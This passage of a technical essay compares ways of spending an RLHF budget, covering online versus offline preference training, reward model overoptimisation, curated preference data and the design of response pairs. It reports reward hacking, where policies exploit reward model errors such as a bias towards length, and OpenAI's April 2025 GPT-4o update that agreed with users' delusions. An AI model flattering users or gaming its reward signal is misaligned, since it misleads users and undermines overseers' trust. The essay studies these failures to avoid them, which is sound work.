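| GRPO, refresh every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

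Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that refreshing the generators' copy of the policy occasionally works about as well as refreshing it constantly, but their results vary by task and benchmark. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. The same interval made training unstable on instruction following, where it is a long wait because 32 updates already cover all 1,000 prompts. Refreshing every ten updates captured 95% of the gain over offline training on AlpacaEval but only 39% on Arena-Hard, where the policy needed a refresh every five updates to catch up. For a team training on human preferences, every five updates is the safer interval. It still lets the generators work through five batches without waiting for the trainer, so a single slow response delays the run far less.

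These gains may overstate how much the policy improved. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy scored 62.8% on AlpacaEval, while the 70B Llama model from the same family scored 43.5%. On Arena-Hard, the 70B model led 56.4 to 50.4. It seems unlikely that a short run on 1,000 prompts made the smaller model so much more helpful than the larger one, and part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from a style that AI judges score highly. Lanchantin and colleagues note that responses kept getting longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, and they picked checkpoints by length-adjusted score to limit the effect.

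Online training on chat also damaged other abilities. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0% when the policy trained only on user prompts. When mathematics problems were mixed into the same run, accuracy reached 57.3% and instruction following was slightly better. A team that trains online therefore needs a wider set of prompts, or it risks losing skills the reward model doesn't measure.

### Sampling only where the old pairs fall short

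Some prompts may not need new responses at all. In Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, the method, called MetaAPO, begins with a dataset of 64,000 preference annotations and checks how strongly the current policy already agrees with each label. A very small neural network turns that agreement into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With probability $1-w$, the policy writes eight new responses to the prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. The loss then combines the two pairs:

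$$w \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{old pair}} + (1-w)\cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{new pair}}$$

Every eight updates, the small network adjusts its weights based on whether the policy matched the new pairs or the old ones more closely in recent batches.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaAPO with offline and online methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model was trained on the same dataset as the offline methods. "Online DPO" is Xiong and colleagues' iterative method, and SimPO is an offline variant of DPO that needs no reference policy.

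| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (offline) | 18.2 | 25.2 | 28.9 |
| SimPO (offline) | 37.3 | 38.2 | 37.8 |
| Online DPO | 43.8 | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| PPO | 45.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| MetaAPO | 47.5 | 43.2 | 43.9 |

MetaAPO sampled new responses for 58% of the prompts and took 53% less time than online DPO and 80% less than PPO. If the 53% saving carried over to the $1,180 online pass in the worked budget, the bill would drop to about $560. The choice of prompts seems to matter, since the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 42.6% when Yang and colleagues sampled for a random half of them. When they sampled for every prompt, it was 46.1%. The 1.4-point gap between that result and selective sampling could be chance on 805 prompts, so the safest reading is that selective sampling costs much less and does no harm.

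The same table weakens the general case for online training. Online DPO scores about 15 points higher than plain DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but less than two points higher than SimPO, and it ties with SimPO on Arena-Hard. With Qwen2.5 7B as the policy, online DPO leads SimPO by six points on length-controlled AlpacaEval but trails it by one on Arena-Hard. Many papers use plain DPO to represent offline training, which makes online training look better than it would against the best offline method.

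### Pairs from a stronger model

The usual objection to relying on the policy's own responses is that a weak policy produces weak ones. A team could generate the response pairs with a much better model instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *InCo-DPO*. For each prompt, they drew five responses from either the policy or Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on that pair with DPO.

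A 7B Mistral model with little post-training did clearly better on AlpacaEval with the stronger model's pairs, but models that had already been instruction-tuned did better with their own. Llama 3 8B reached 48.1% with its own pairs and 46.9% with Qwen's, and Gemma 2 9B reached 68.4% with its own and 65.8% with Qwen's. The choice of stronger model also made a large difference. Gemma reached only 57.2% with pairs from Athene-70B, another large open model.

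Wang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between quality and familiarity. Responses from the 72B model scored higher, but the policy itself would rarely write them. For a weak policy, the gain in quality outweighs this mismatch, but a tuned policy already writes decent responses and has less to gain.

This limits the case for online training but doesn't refute it. Wang and colleagues sampled their "on-policy" pairs before training and never refreshed them, so both arms of their comparison are offline in the sense used here. Their result concerns where the responses in a fixed dataset should come from. For Llama 3 8B, the source changed the score by about one point, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues gained 30 points on a similar model by refreshing its responses during training. The two papers used different prompts and reward models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that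 refreshing responses matters more than the source of the first batch. For a barely tuned base model, a sensible order would be to train on a stronger model's responses first and go online afterwards. Generating those responses takes about nine times as much compute per token with a 72B model as with an 8B one.

### Responses the policy almost never writes

Online training can only reinforce what the policy samples. In the worked budget, the policy writes 480,000 responses. If one response in a thousand shows a good habit, such as asking a clarifying question before giving advice, the reward model will score about 480 examples of it, and training can make it common. If the habit appears once in a million responses, it will probably never come up. The limit that protects online training from runaway probabilities also restricts how much it can boost rare good responses. With the clipped scores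 from the coverage example, even the ideal policy would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to only about one in 18,000.

In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the problems in each batch because the samples were all right or all wrong, which left no pair to train on. GRPO has the same difficulty when all the rewards in a group are equal. Online training can also narrow the range of responses further. In all of Lanchantin and colleagues' online mathematics runs, the policy's choice of next token became much less varied as training went on, and adding a loss term to keep it varied didn't reliably help. The narrowing was milder on instruction following, where a reward model gives graded scores and two responses rarely tie.

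Drawing more samples per prompt helps with uncommon responses, but the policy needs outside help to produce rarer ones. Wang and colleagues provide this help with little compute by having the stronger model write only the first two to eight tokens of a response, which the policy then finishes. When one prompt asked for an account of a specific event, the policy refused on its own but described one in detail when the response began with "A few years ago". With pairs made this way, Gemma 2 9B rose from 68.4% to 71.9% on AlpacaEval. The responses scored nearly as well as those written entirely by the stronger model and were almost as typical of the policy as those it wrote alone.

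Before a team pays for online training, it can check whether its starting model ever produces good responses. For example, it can sample 64 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and have people read the highest-scoring ones and a random selection of the rest. If some are good, online training can make such responses more common, provided the reward model ranks them above the others. If none are, the team should first spend money on demonstrations or a stronger starting model.

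## The case for spending on the reward model

Every reward model sometimes ranks bad responses above good ones. Early in training this matters little, because higher-scoring responses are mostly better. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, the reward model overrates more and more of the top-scoring responses, and overoptimisation begins. Researchers who favour spending the budget on the reward model argue that a better one delays overoptimisation, and that a team gains nothing from more sampling after overoptimisation begins.

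### Measuring overoptimisation

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which replaced human annotators with a gold evaluator, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. A GPT-3 policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold evaluator labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way, set 10% aside for testing, and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using best-of-n sampling and PPO, and scored the results with the gold evaluator.

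One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a reward model with 12 million parameters chose from ten responses, it picked "A sponge". When it chose from 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. It gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold evaluator gave them −0.34 and 0.48. (With 30,000 responses the winner was a definition of a pothole. The gold evaluator slightly preferred that to the sponge, so it makes mistakes too.)

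Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ the gold evaluator's average score, set to zero at the start. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast true quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The best-of-n formula was chosen based on results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

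Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. In best-of-n, $a$ and $b$ both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fitted every size.

The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised true quality and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients didn't follow a simple formula. Extra compute didn't make up for missing labels in this experiment. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

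### What a smaller b is worth

With best-of-n, true reward peaks at $d = a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$. The table shows two hypothetical reward models with $a = 1$. The number of samples follows from the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, which is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

| Samples per prompt | $d$ | True reward, $b = 0.25$ | True reward, $b = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.20 |
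| about 1,400 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With the first reward model, true reward peaks at 147 samples, and a team that draws ten times as many gets worse responses. If it keeps 147 samples and switches to the second model, true reward rises by 20%. Drawing more samples after that adds only another 0.05 to true reward. At six samples the two models are nearly equal, so a team that optimises very lightly has little reason to spend compute on the better one.

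Reinforcement learning shows the same pattern more strongly. Its formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $4.5$ and raises the true reward at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79. But at $d = 1$ the logarithm is zero, so $R = a$ whatever the value of $b$. Gao and colleagues doubt their formula near the start of training, so this result may not hold exactly, but it suggests that a larger reward model helps only in runs long enough to move the policy well away from its starting point.

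Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty and using a larger policy, and neither moved the peak much. The KL penalty worked like stopping the run early. The policy moved less, but its true quality at any given distance from its starting point was no better. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, gained less from training, and peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

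Random noise in the scores can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality. Then each extra point of score brings an average of 0.8 points of true quality, however far optimisation goes. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer responses were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mostly to errors of this kind.

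This is also why renewing the reward model should help. If a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra true reward of $b\,d\log k$. This prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates as the measure of true quality. The formula fits well, but so does a curve quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-n shape. The rise and fall in true quality therefore seems more reliable than either formula.

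The missing law for data arrived only last month. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat alignment as choosing the best of many independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, when the only information is a set of $M$ comparisons. They prove that

$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

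where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the chance that a given response in the data is a possible answer to the current prompt. Until $K$ reaches the second term, moving the policy further can raise the limit. After that, only more labels can.

Adding labels raises the limit on true reward very slowly. For 60,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the second term is 11.7. Doubling the labels adds 0.7 to that term and raises the limit by 3%. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, doubling the labels raises the limit by 7%.

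Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For each reward model, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation, and curves based on $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. Plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest reward model equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns from adding comparisons clearly diminish.

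Aouad and colleagues' results don't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more varied prompts, because they added labels by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each. Their smallest dataset covered only two prompts and their largest 1,000. They also trained no policies. According to *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF, PPO moves a policy about ten times as far in KL divergence as best-of-n does for the same improvement, so 11.7 isn't a reliable stopping point for a team using PPO.

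The same lecture describes how Anthropic looked for overoptimisation without a gold evaluator. It split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. When the two models' scores diverge, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the model it was trained against. The method cannot detect errors that both models learned from the same annotators.

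Such shared errors can reach users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with nearly anything, including a user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew it three days later. As Lambert recounts, OpenAI had trained a reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal outweighed the others in reinforcement learning. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials had preferred it. A reward model that predicted the ratings more accurately might have made the problem worse. Gold-evaluator experiments can't detect this problem, because they treat the evaluator's output as correct by definition.

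### One reward model, many uses

A team can use one reward model to train many policies, whereas an online pass improves only one. In the worked budget, 60,000 human labels and the training of an 8B reward model cost about $60,050, compared with $1,180 for an online pass. If the team trains only one policy, the reward model accounts for 98% of the bill. Over 20 runs, its cost falls to about $3,000 per run. A team that tries several settings and occasionally changes its base model could easily do 20 runs.

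The same reward model can also filter training data or select outputs in best-of-n sampling, which works even when the team can't change the policy's weights. Replacing judges with scoring models could cut the cost of filtering and evaluation by orders of magnitude, according to *RLHF roundup* in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

Reuse has a limit, because the labels go out of date as new policies replace the models that wrote the labelled responses.

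### What curated data bought

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, spent about nine months improving preference data. They gathered 40 million response pairs, almost all from public datasets, and kept 26 million. In the first stage, annotators checked labels using search engines, code execution and language models. Language model judges then labelled many more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. After each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs to label next. In the second stage, reward models and judges filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help.

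The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven reward model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. In tests on an earlier version of the data, 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to outperform the 70B one, while adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement.

Labels improved the reward model much more when annotators had written guidelines and outside tools. A reward model trained only on the initial data averaged 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw just the conversation and the two responses raised that average by 0.4 points, while labels from the same annotators with guidelines and tools raised it by 3.2. In a separate comparison, filtering by judges alone added 0.1 points.

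Liu and colleagues report collecting 2,000 to 3,000 human labels a week at $0.10 to $0.70 each. Over nine months, that is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels for $8,000 to $82,000, not counting the unpaid work of several authors or the compute for the judges. They also outline a $50,000 budget for a team that wants to repeat the work. Half pays for 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, and the other half is meant to cover 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each and automatic filtering of several million pairs. But the AI labels alone would use up that $25,000, so the filtering would cost extra. Even without the filtering, the team would have more pairs than the 290,000 that were enough to beat the old 70B model.

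To test whether these benchmark gains carried over to policies, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning against four reward models. The table gives the resulting policies' scores on three sets of chat prompts, along with an average that also includes a newer version of Arena-Hard.

| Reward model used to train the policy | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | WildBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
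| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 12.6 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 33.2 |
| Earlier Skywork, 8B | 9.7 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 31.6 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 14.0 | 58.5 | 61.5 | 34.4 |
| Skywork V2, 4B | 18.8 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 38.2 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 20.8 | 66.5 | 70.2 | 40.9 |

These results strongly support spending on the reward model. The policy trained against the earlier 8B model did worse than supervised fine-tuning alone, while the one trained against the new 8B model gained 7.7 points. The new 4B model also beat the old 27B one and takes far less compute to run. However, AI judges score all these benchmarks, and the training prompts came from the Skywork data pool, which may favour the reward models trained on it.

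Skywork released these models, so another team can use them without paying for the data. In the worked budget, using the new 8B model would take no more compute than using a reward model the team trained itself.

### More computation per verdict

Another way to improve a reward model is to use more compute each time it judges responses. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge. For each prompt, the judge writes its own criteria, criticises the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. It was trained using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for ranking the best response first and −1 otherwise.

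The judge samples its text, so it can assess the same responses many times with different criteria. The system adds up the scores, and a second model can first discard the half of the verdicts that look least reliable. The table shows averages across four reward model benchmarks.

| Method (all 27B) | Average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring model trained on compatible data | 68.6 |
| Judge, one random verdict | 67.9 |
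| Judge, one verdict using the likeliest token at each step | 69.9 |
| Judge, 32 random verdicts | 71.0 |
| Judge, 32 random verdicts, worse half discarded | 72.8 |

The DeepSeek paper measures its gains of 3.1 and 4.9 points against a single randomly sampled verdict. A team that wanted only one verdict would have the judge pick the most likely token at each step, and the gains over that baseline are 1.1 and 2.9 points. On one of the four benchmarks, which tests agreement with real human preferences, the ordinary scoring model still beat the best version of the judge, 68.3 to 67.2.

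If each verdict takes 500 tokens per response, 32 verdicts from a 27B judge would add about 415 units to the worked budget, nearly ten times the compute of the entire online pass. Better data looks like a better use of the budget here. The Skywork V2 model with only 1.7 billion parameters averages 76.6 on the same four benchmarks with a single pass over each response. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek also left the use of their judge in online training to future work, so they offer no evidence that its benchmark gains lead to a better policy.

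### When a larger reward model barely helps

The main objection to this approach comes from an experiment that changed one part of the training recipe at a time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and tested each policy on 11 benchmarks in areas including safety and coding. The table shows the results for one sequence of these changes.

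| Change | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 | |
| DPO on Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness data | 58.1 | +1.3 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset | 61.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO with a 13B reward model, same data | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| PPO with a 70B reward model, same data | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| Prompt set with more mathematics and coding | 62.4 | −0.4 |

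When choosing among 16 responses from the fine-tuned model, the 70B reward model raised the average score on benchmarks with longer answers by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the 13B one. Most of that advantage disappeared in PPO. The remaining gain was mostly in arithmetic, where accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark rose from 53% to 58%, and to 62% when the policy trained on that benchmark's own practice problems. Ivison and colleagues still recommend a large reward model, but add that the 13B one does almost as well if compute is limited. Interconnects reports that the larger model improved only some benchmarks, and not reliably.

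One reply is that 13 to 70 billion parameters is a fairly small step. On a logarithmic scale, it covers only a quarter of the thousandfold range of reward model sizes that Gao and colleagues compared. Ivison and colleagues also found that the 70B reward model worked well with a lower KL penalty, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. That fits Gao's formula for reinforcement learning, in which the reward model's size matters little until the policy has moved some distance.

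Repeating the experiment with Llama 3 8B as the policy strengthens the case only slightly. Replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one raised the average score from 64.9 to 65.8, but the gain came from reasoning and truthfulness, while instruction following fell by 0.2 points.

The better reply is that these results are only about size, and better data can also improve a reward model. When Ivison and colleagues kept PPO and the 13B reward model but switched from Anthropic's data to the same amount of UltraFeedback data, the average score rose from 57.9 to 62.2, about seven times the gain from the 70B model. The switch also changed the training prompts, but changing the prompts alone always moved this policy's average by less than a point. Skywork's policy results also suggest that data matters, since its two 8B reward models differed mainly in their data. A team with a usable 8B reward model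 should therefore look for one trained on better labels before spending compute on a 70B one.

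## The argument that a reward model is only as good as its response pairs

Skywork's gains came from better data, but "better data" can mean more careful labels, better responses to label, or more of both. One view puts nearly all the weight on the responses. If it is right, a team should fix its response pairs before it pays for a larger reward model or a longer policy run. The argument has four steps:

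1. The reward model's loss depends only on the difference in score between the two responses of a pair.
2. If a quality never differs within a pair, or only ever differs together with another quality, the labels contain no information about how much it should count on its own.
3. Training moves the policy towards responses that score highly, and few labelled pairs contain responses like these.
4. A larger reward model fitted to the same pairs therefore has the same gaps, and a longer policy run is more likely to find them.

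### When the correct response is always the longer one

Suppose a reward model scores a response only on whether it is correct ($c$ is 1 or 0) and how long it is ($\ell$, in units of 100 words).

$$r = w_c\,c + w_\ell\,\ell$$

In every labelled pair, the correct response is one unit longer than the wrong one. The difference in score is always $w_c + w_\ell$, so the loss depends only on this sum. If annotators choose the correct response 95% of the time, the loss is lowest when the sum is about 3. The last column of the table compares a wrong response with a correct one that is three units shorter.

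| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Average loss | Lead of the long wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | −3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.20 | 9 |

The data support every row equally. Training that starts with both weights at zero ends in the middle row, because every pair changes both weights by the same amount. That reward model scores the long wrong response three points higher than the short correct one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective would multiply the odds of the wrong response against the correct one by $e^6$, or about 400.

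More pairs of this kind make the sum of the two weights more precise, but the split between them, which is what matters, stays as uncertain as before. The standard error of the sum falls from about 0.15 with 1,000 labels to about 0.02 with 60,000. A larger reward model would have the same ambiguity, and training the policy for longer would only give it more time to learn padding.

If we add a pair in which the correct response is one unit shorter, its score difference is $w_c - w_\ell$. This is zero in the middle row, so the reward model with those weights predicts that annotators will split evenly. One label for the short correct response raises the weight on correctness and lowers the weight on length, but it doesn't show how far the weights should move. If annotators label 100 such pairs and choose the correct response in 95 of them, the fitted weights come out close to 3 and 0, which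 60,000 labels of the other kind could not determine.

When people talk about good pairs, they can mean where the responses came from, how much the two responses differ in quality, or how much the label adds to what the reward model could already predict. In the example, the same policy could have written both kinds of pair, and if users care only about correctness, the gap in quality is the same too. Only the information in the label differs. All three rows of the table predict a 95% preference for the correct response when it is longer, as it usually is, so the label on such a pair can't help distinguish between them. When the correct response is shorter, they predict 95%, 50% and 5%. If the three rows seemed equally likely beforehand, this label provides almost half a bit of information about which is right.

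### Whose responses the pairs contain

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) formalize the third step in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a team had unlimited labels on pairs from the starting policy, its reward model would be the best available approximation of human preferences on that policy's responses. Once training has changed the policy, different reward model parameters would usually fit the new responses better, and more labels on the old responses would never lead to those parameters.

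This result assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. If it could, unlimited pairs from the starting policy would be enough, because a language model gives every response some probability. A larger reward model can therefore help in principle, because it can fit preferences more closely. In practice, the number of pairs is limited. A dataset of 60,000 pairs contains 120,000 responses, so a type of response that the starting policy produces once in a million responses will probably be missing.

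Companies have long acted as if pairs from the current model were worth paying for. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, concedes that the need for such pairs "is not well documented". His evidence is that the developers of early Claude models and Llama 2 reported several rounds of training, with 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2. That is evidence of what these developers believed, but it doesn't separate the benefit of fresh pairs from the benefit of more pairs.

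In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared reward models trained on response pairs from different sources, using 5,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, they generated one pair with the starting policy, Qwen3 8B Base, and another with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs. They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set and on both together, and trained the policy against each reward model with GRPO. GPT-4.1 also judged the resulting policies against Qwen3 8B, the finished version of the same base model. HealthBench is a medical benchmark that scores responses on criteria curated by experts.

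| Pairs used to train the reward model | Number of pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the starting policy | 5,000 | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| From Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,000 | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 10,000 | 30.7% | 0.303 |

With equal numbers of pairs, the policy's own responses did better on both measures. The gap in win rate is a little over twice its standard error on 1,000 test prompts, and that standard error excludes variation between training runs. The combined set had the highest win rate, but it was also twice as large, and Zhang and colleagues did not test 10,000 pairs from the policy alone. The combined set did not improve HealthBench scores. The researchers suspect that the stronger model's pairs mainly taught the reward model surface features that appeal to an AI judge.

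The advantage of the policy's own pairs probably shrinks as the dataset grows. Zhang and colleagues point out that other teams, Skywork among them, have trained good reward models on pairs from other models, with up to 20 million pairs instead of 5,000. With millions of pairs from many models, some will resemble almost anything the policy writes. A hospital with 5,000 labelled pairs can't count on this. (InCo-DPO, which trained policies directly on pairs, also found that tuned models did slightly better with their own.)

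### Getting more out of old pairs

If response pairs lose value as the policy moves away from them, a team might recover some of that value without new labels by giving more weight to the old pairs that still resemble the policy's current outputs.

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tried this on GPT-2 Medium, which has only 345 million parameters. They paused training, had the policy answer the prompts in a preference dataset, and used an embedding model (which turns a text into a list of numbers) to compare the style of the policy's answers with that of the labelled responses. They kept the 2,000 most similar pairs, trained the reward model on them, and continued with PPO. "On-policy" in their study therefore means old pairs that resemble the policy's output but were not written by it.

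They tested four ways of choosing the 2,000 pairs. The first comparison was against a policy whose reward model had trained on 2,000 random pairs, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The four versions won between 50% and 56% of comparisons after one round. After a second round, with a new selection of 2,000 pairs that overlapped heavily with the first, they won 53% to 59%. Against a policy whose reward model had trained on 75,000 pairs, they won 36% to 40% after one round. After the second round, two versions won 55% and the other two won 41%.

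Beating 75,000 pairs with about 4,000 would greatly reduce the data needed, but the results are inconsistent. The version that did best against the small baseline, at 59%, was also one of the two that scored only 41% against the large one. Krishna and Sahoo acknowledge that they ran only two rounds, on a very small model, without human judges. Their results make filtering worth trying on a modern model but aren't enough to support a budget decision.

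Ackermann and colleagues keep all the old pairs and change how much each one counts. A pair's weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write each of the two responses, the pair counts four times as much. The method retrains the reward model with these weights, trains the policy further, and repeats. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, ordinary PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and three stages of the new method won 73.6%. An 8B Skywork reward model, treated as the gold standard, judged the comparisons. The method also improved results for larger Pythia policies and for Qwen2.5, though the gains on a chatbot task were only about three to four points.

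Most of the improvement may come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the pairs. At each new stage, Ackermann and colleagues also measure the penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one. In a test with a single random seed, this change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full two-stage method reached 68.6%. A third stage raised the win rate to 71.7%.

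The weights were also nearly uniform. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs would dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that became a million times more likely under the new policy would then count at most 1.4% more than one whose likelihood didn't change. The experiment is therefore better evidence for moving the KL reference than for reweighting old pairs.

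No reweighting of the pairs could fix the length example. Every pair there has the same score difference, so the weighted loss still depends only on the sum of the reward model's two weights. Reweighting and filtering can make better use of information already in the dataset, but they cannot add a missing comparison.

### Models that read both responses

Another way to keep response pairs useful for longer is to change what the model learns from them. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the scoring model with a preference model, which compares two responses side by side, like the one Dong and colleagues trained. They expect a preference model to depend much less than a scoring model on which policy wrote the training pairs.

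Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 73% of the time. A scoring model represents a 73% preference as a one-point lead. If it is trained only on the pairs A–B and B–C, it puts A two points above C and predicts that A wins 88% of the time. If it is trained only on A–C pairs, it puts A one point above C. The scores therefore depend on which pairs the team sampled. A preference model can predict 73% for all three pairs, and its best prediction for one pair doesn't depend on how often the others appeared.

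Munos and colleagues state that this holds exactly only in an ideal case, where the model can represent any preferences and has enough data everywhere. With limited data, a preference model, like a reward model, is less accurate where training pairs are rare. It also has no protection against the problem in the length example, because its training data contains no pairs of a short correct response and a long wrong one.

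The experiments by Munos and colleagues are inconclusive. On a summarisation task, with PaLM 2 as the judge, the best version of their method won 59.8% of comparisons with an ordinary RLHF policy, but another version lost narrowly. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the two approaches used different models to judge responses during training.

Using a preference model adds little to the total compute. If it compares each response in the worked budget with one other response to the same prompt, it processes 1,500 tokens instead of 1,000, and scoring rises from 7.7 to 11.5 units of compute. The extra compute may be worthwhile for a team whose annotators' preferences don't fit a single scale, but the team would still need good response pairs.

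### How far apart the two responses should be

A pair of nearly identical responses produces a label close to a coin toss. At the other extreme, if one response is excellent and the other is gibberish, anyone could have predicted the label. The Bradley-Terry formula makes this trade-off exact when the two responses differ in one feature only. If their true scores are $g$ points apart, the information that a label provides about how strongly the feature should count is proportional to

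$$g^2\,\sigma(g)\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

A label provides the most information when the two responses are about 2.4 points apart, a gap at which annotators pick the better response 92% of the time. A label on a pair half a point apart provides about 13% as much information, and one on a pair eight points apart provides about 5%.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a similar pattern by experiment. They drew 200 responses to each prompt from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and scored them with an existing reward model. For each prompt they marked seven positions in the scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. These positions make 21 kinds of pair. For each model, they trained a separate policy with DPO on each kind, 84 policies in total, and compared them by length-controlled win rate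 on AlpacaEval 2.

Pairs of responses with similar scores gave poor results. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached only 34.6% when the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean score and the rejected one was one standard deviation above it. The same model reached 48.2% when the rejected response was instead two standard deviations below the mean, about three points more than with the usual pairing of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The usual pairing also produced the smallest training loss of the six datasets for which Xiao and colleagues recorded it, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting.

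This is indirect evidence about reward models, because the pairs were used to train policies. A reward model also supplied both the scores and the labels, so the labels don't reflect the uncertainty annotators might have about close pairs. The pairs that are useful for training a policy to give good responses may also differ from those that are useful for learning what good responses are. Still, a moderately wide gap is better than either extreme in both the experiment and the formula.

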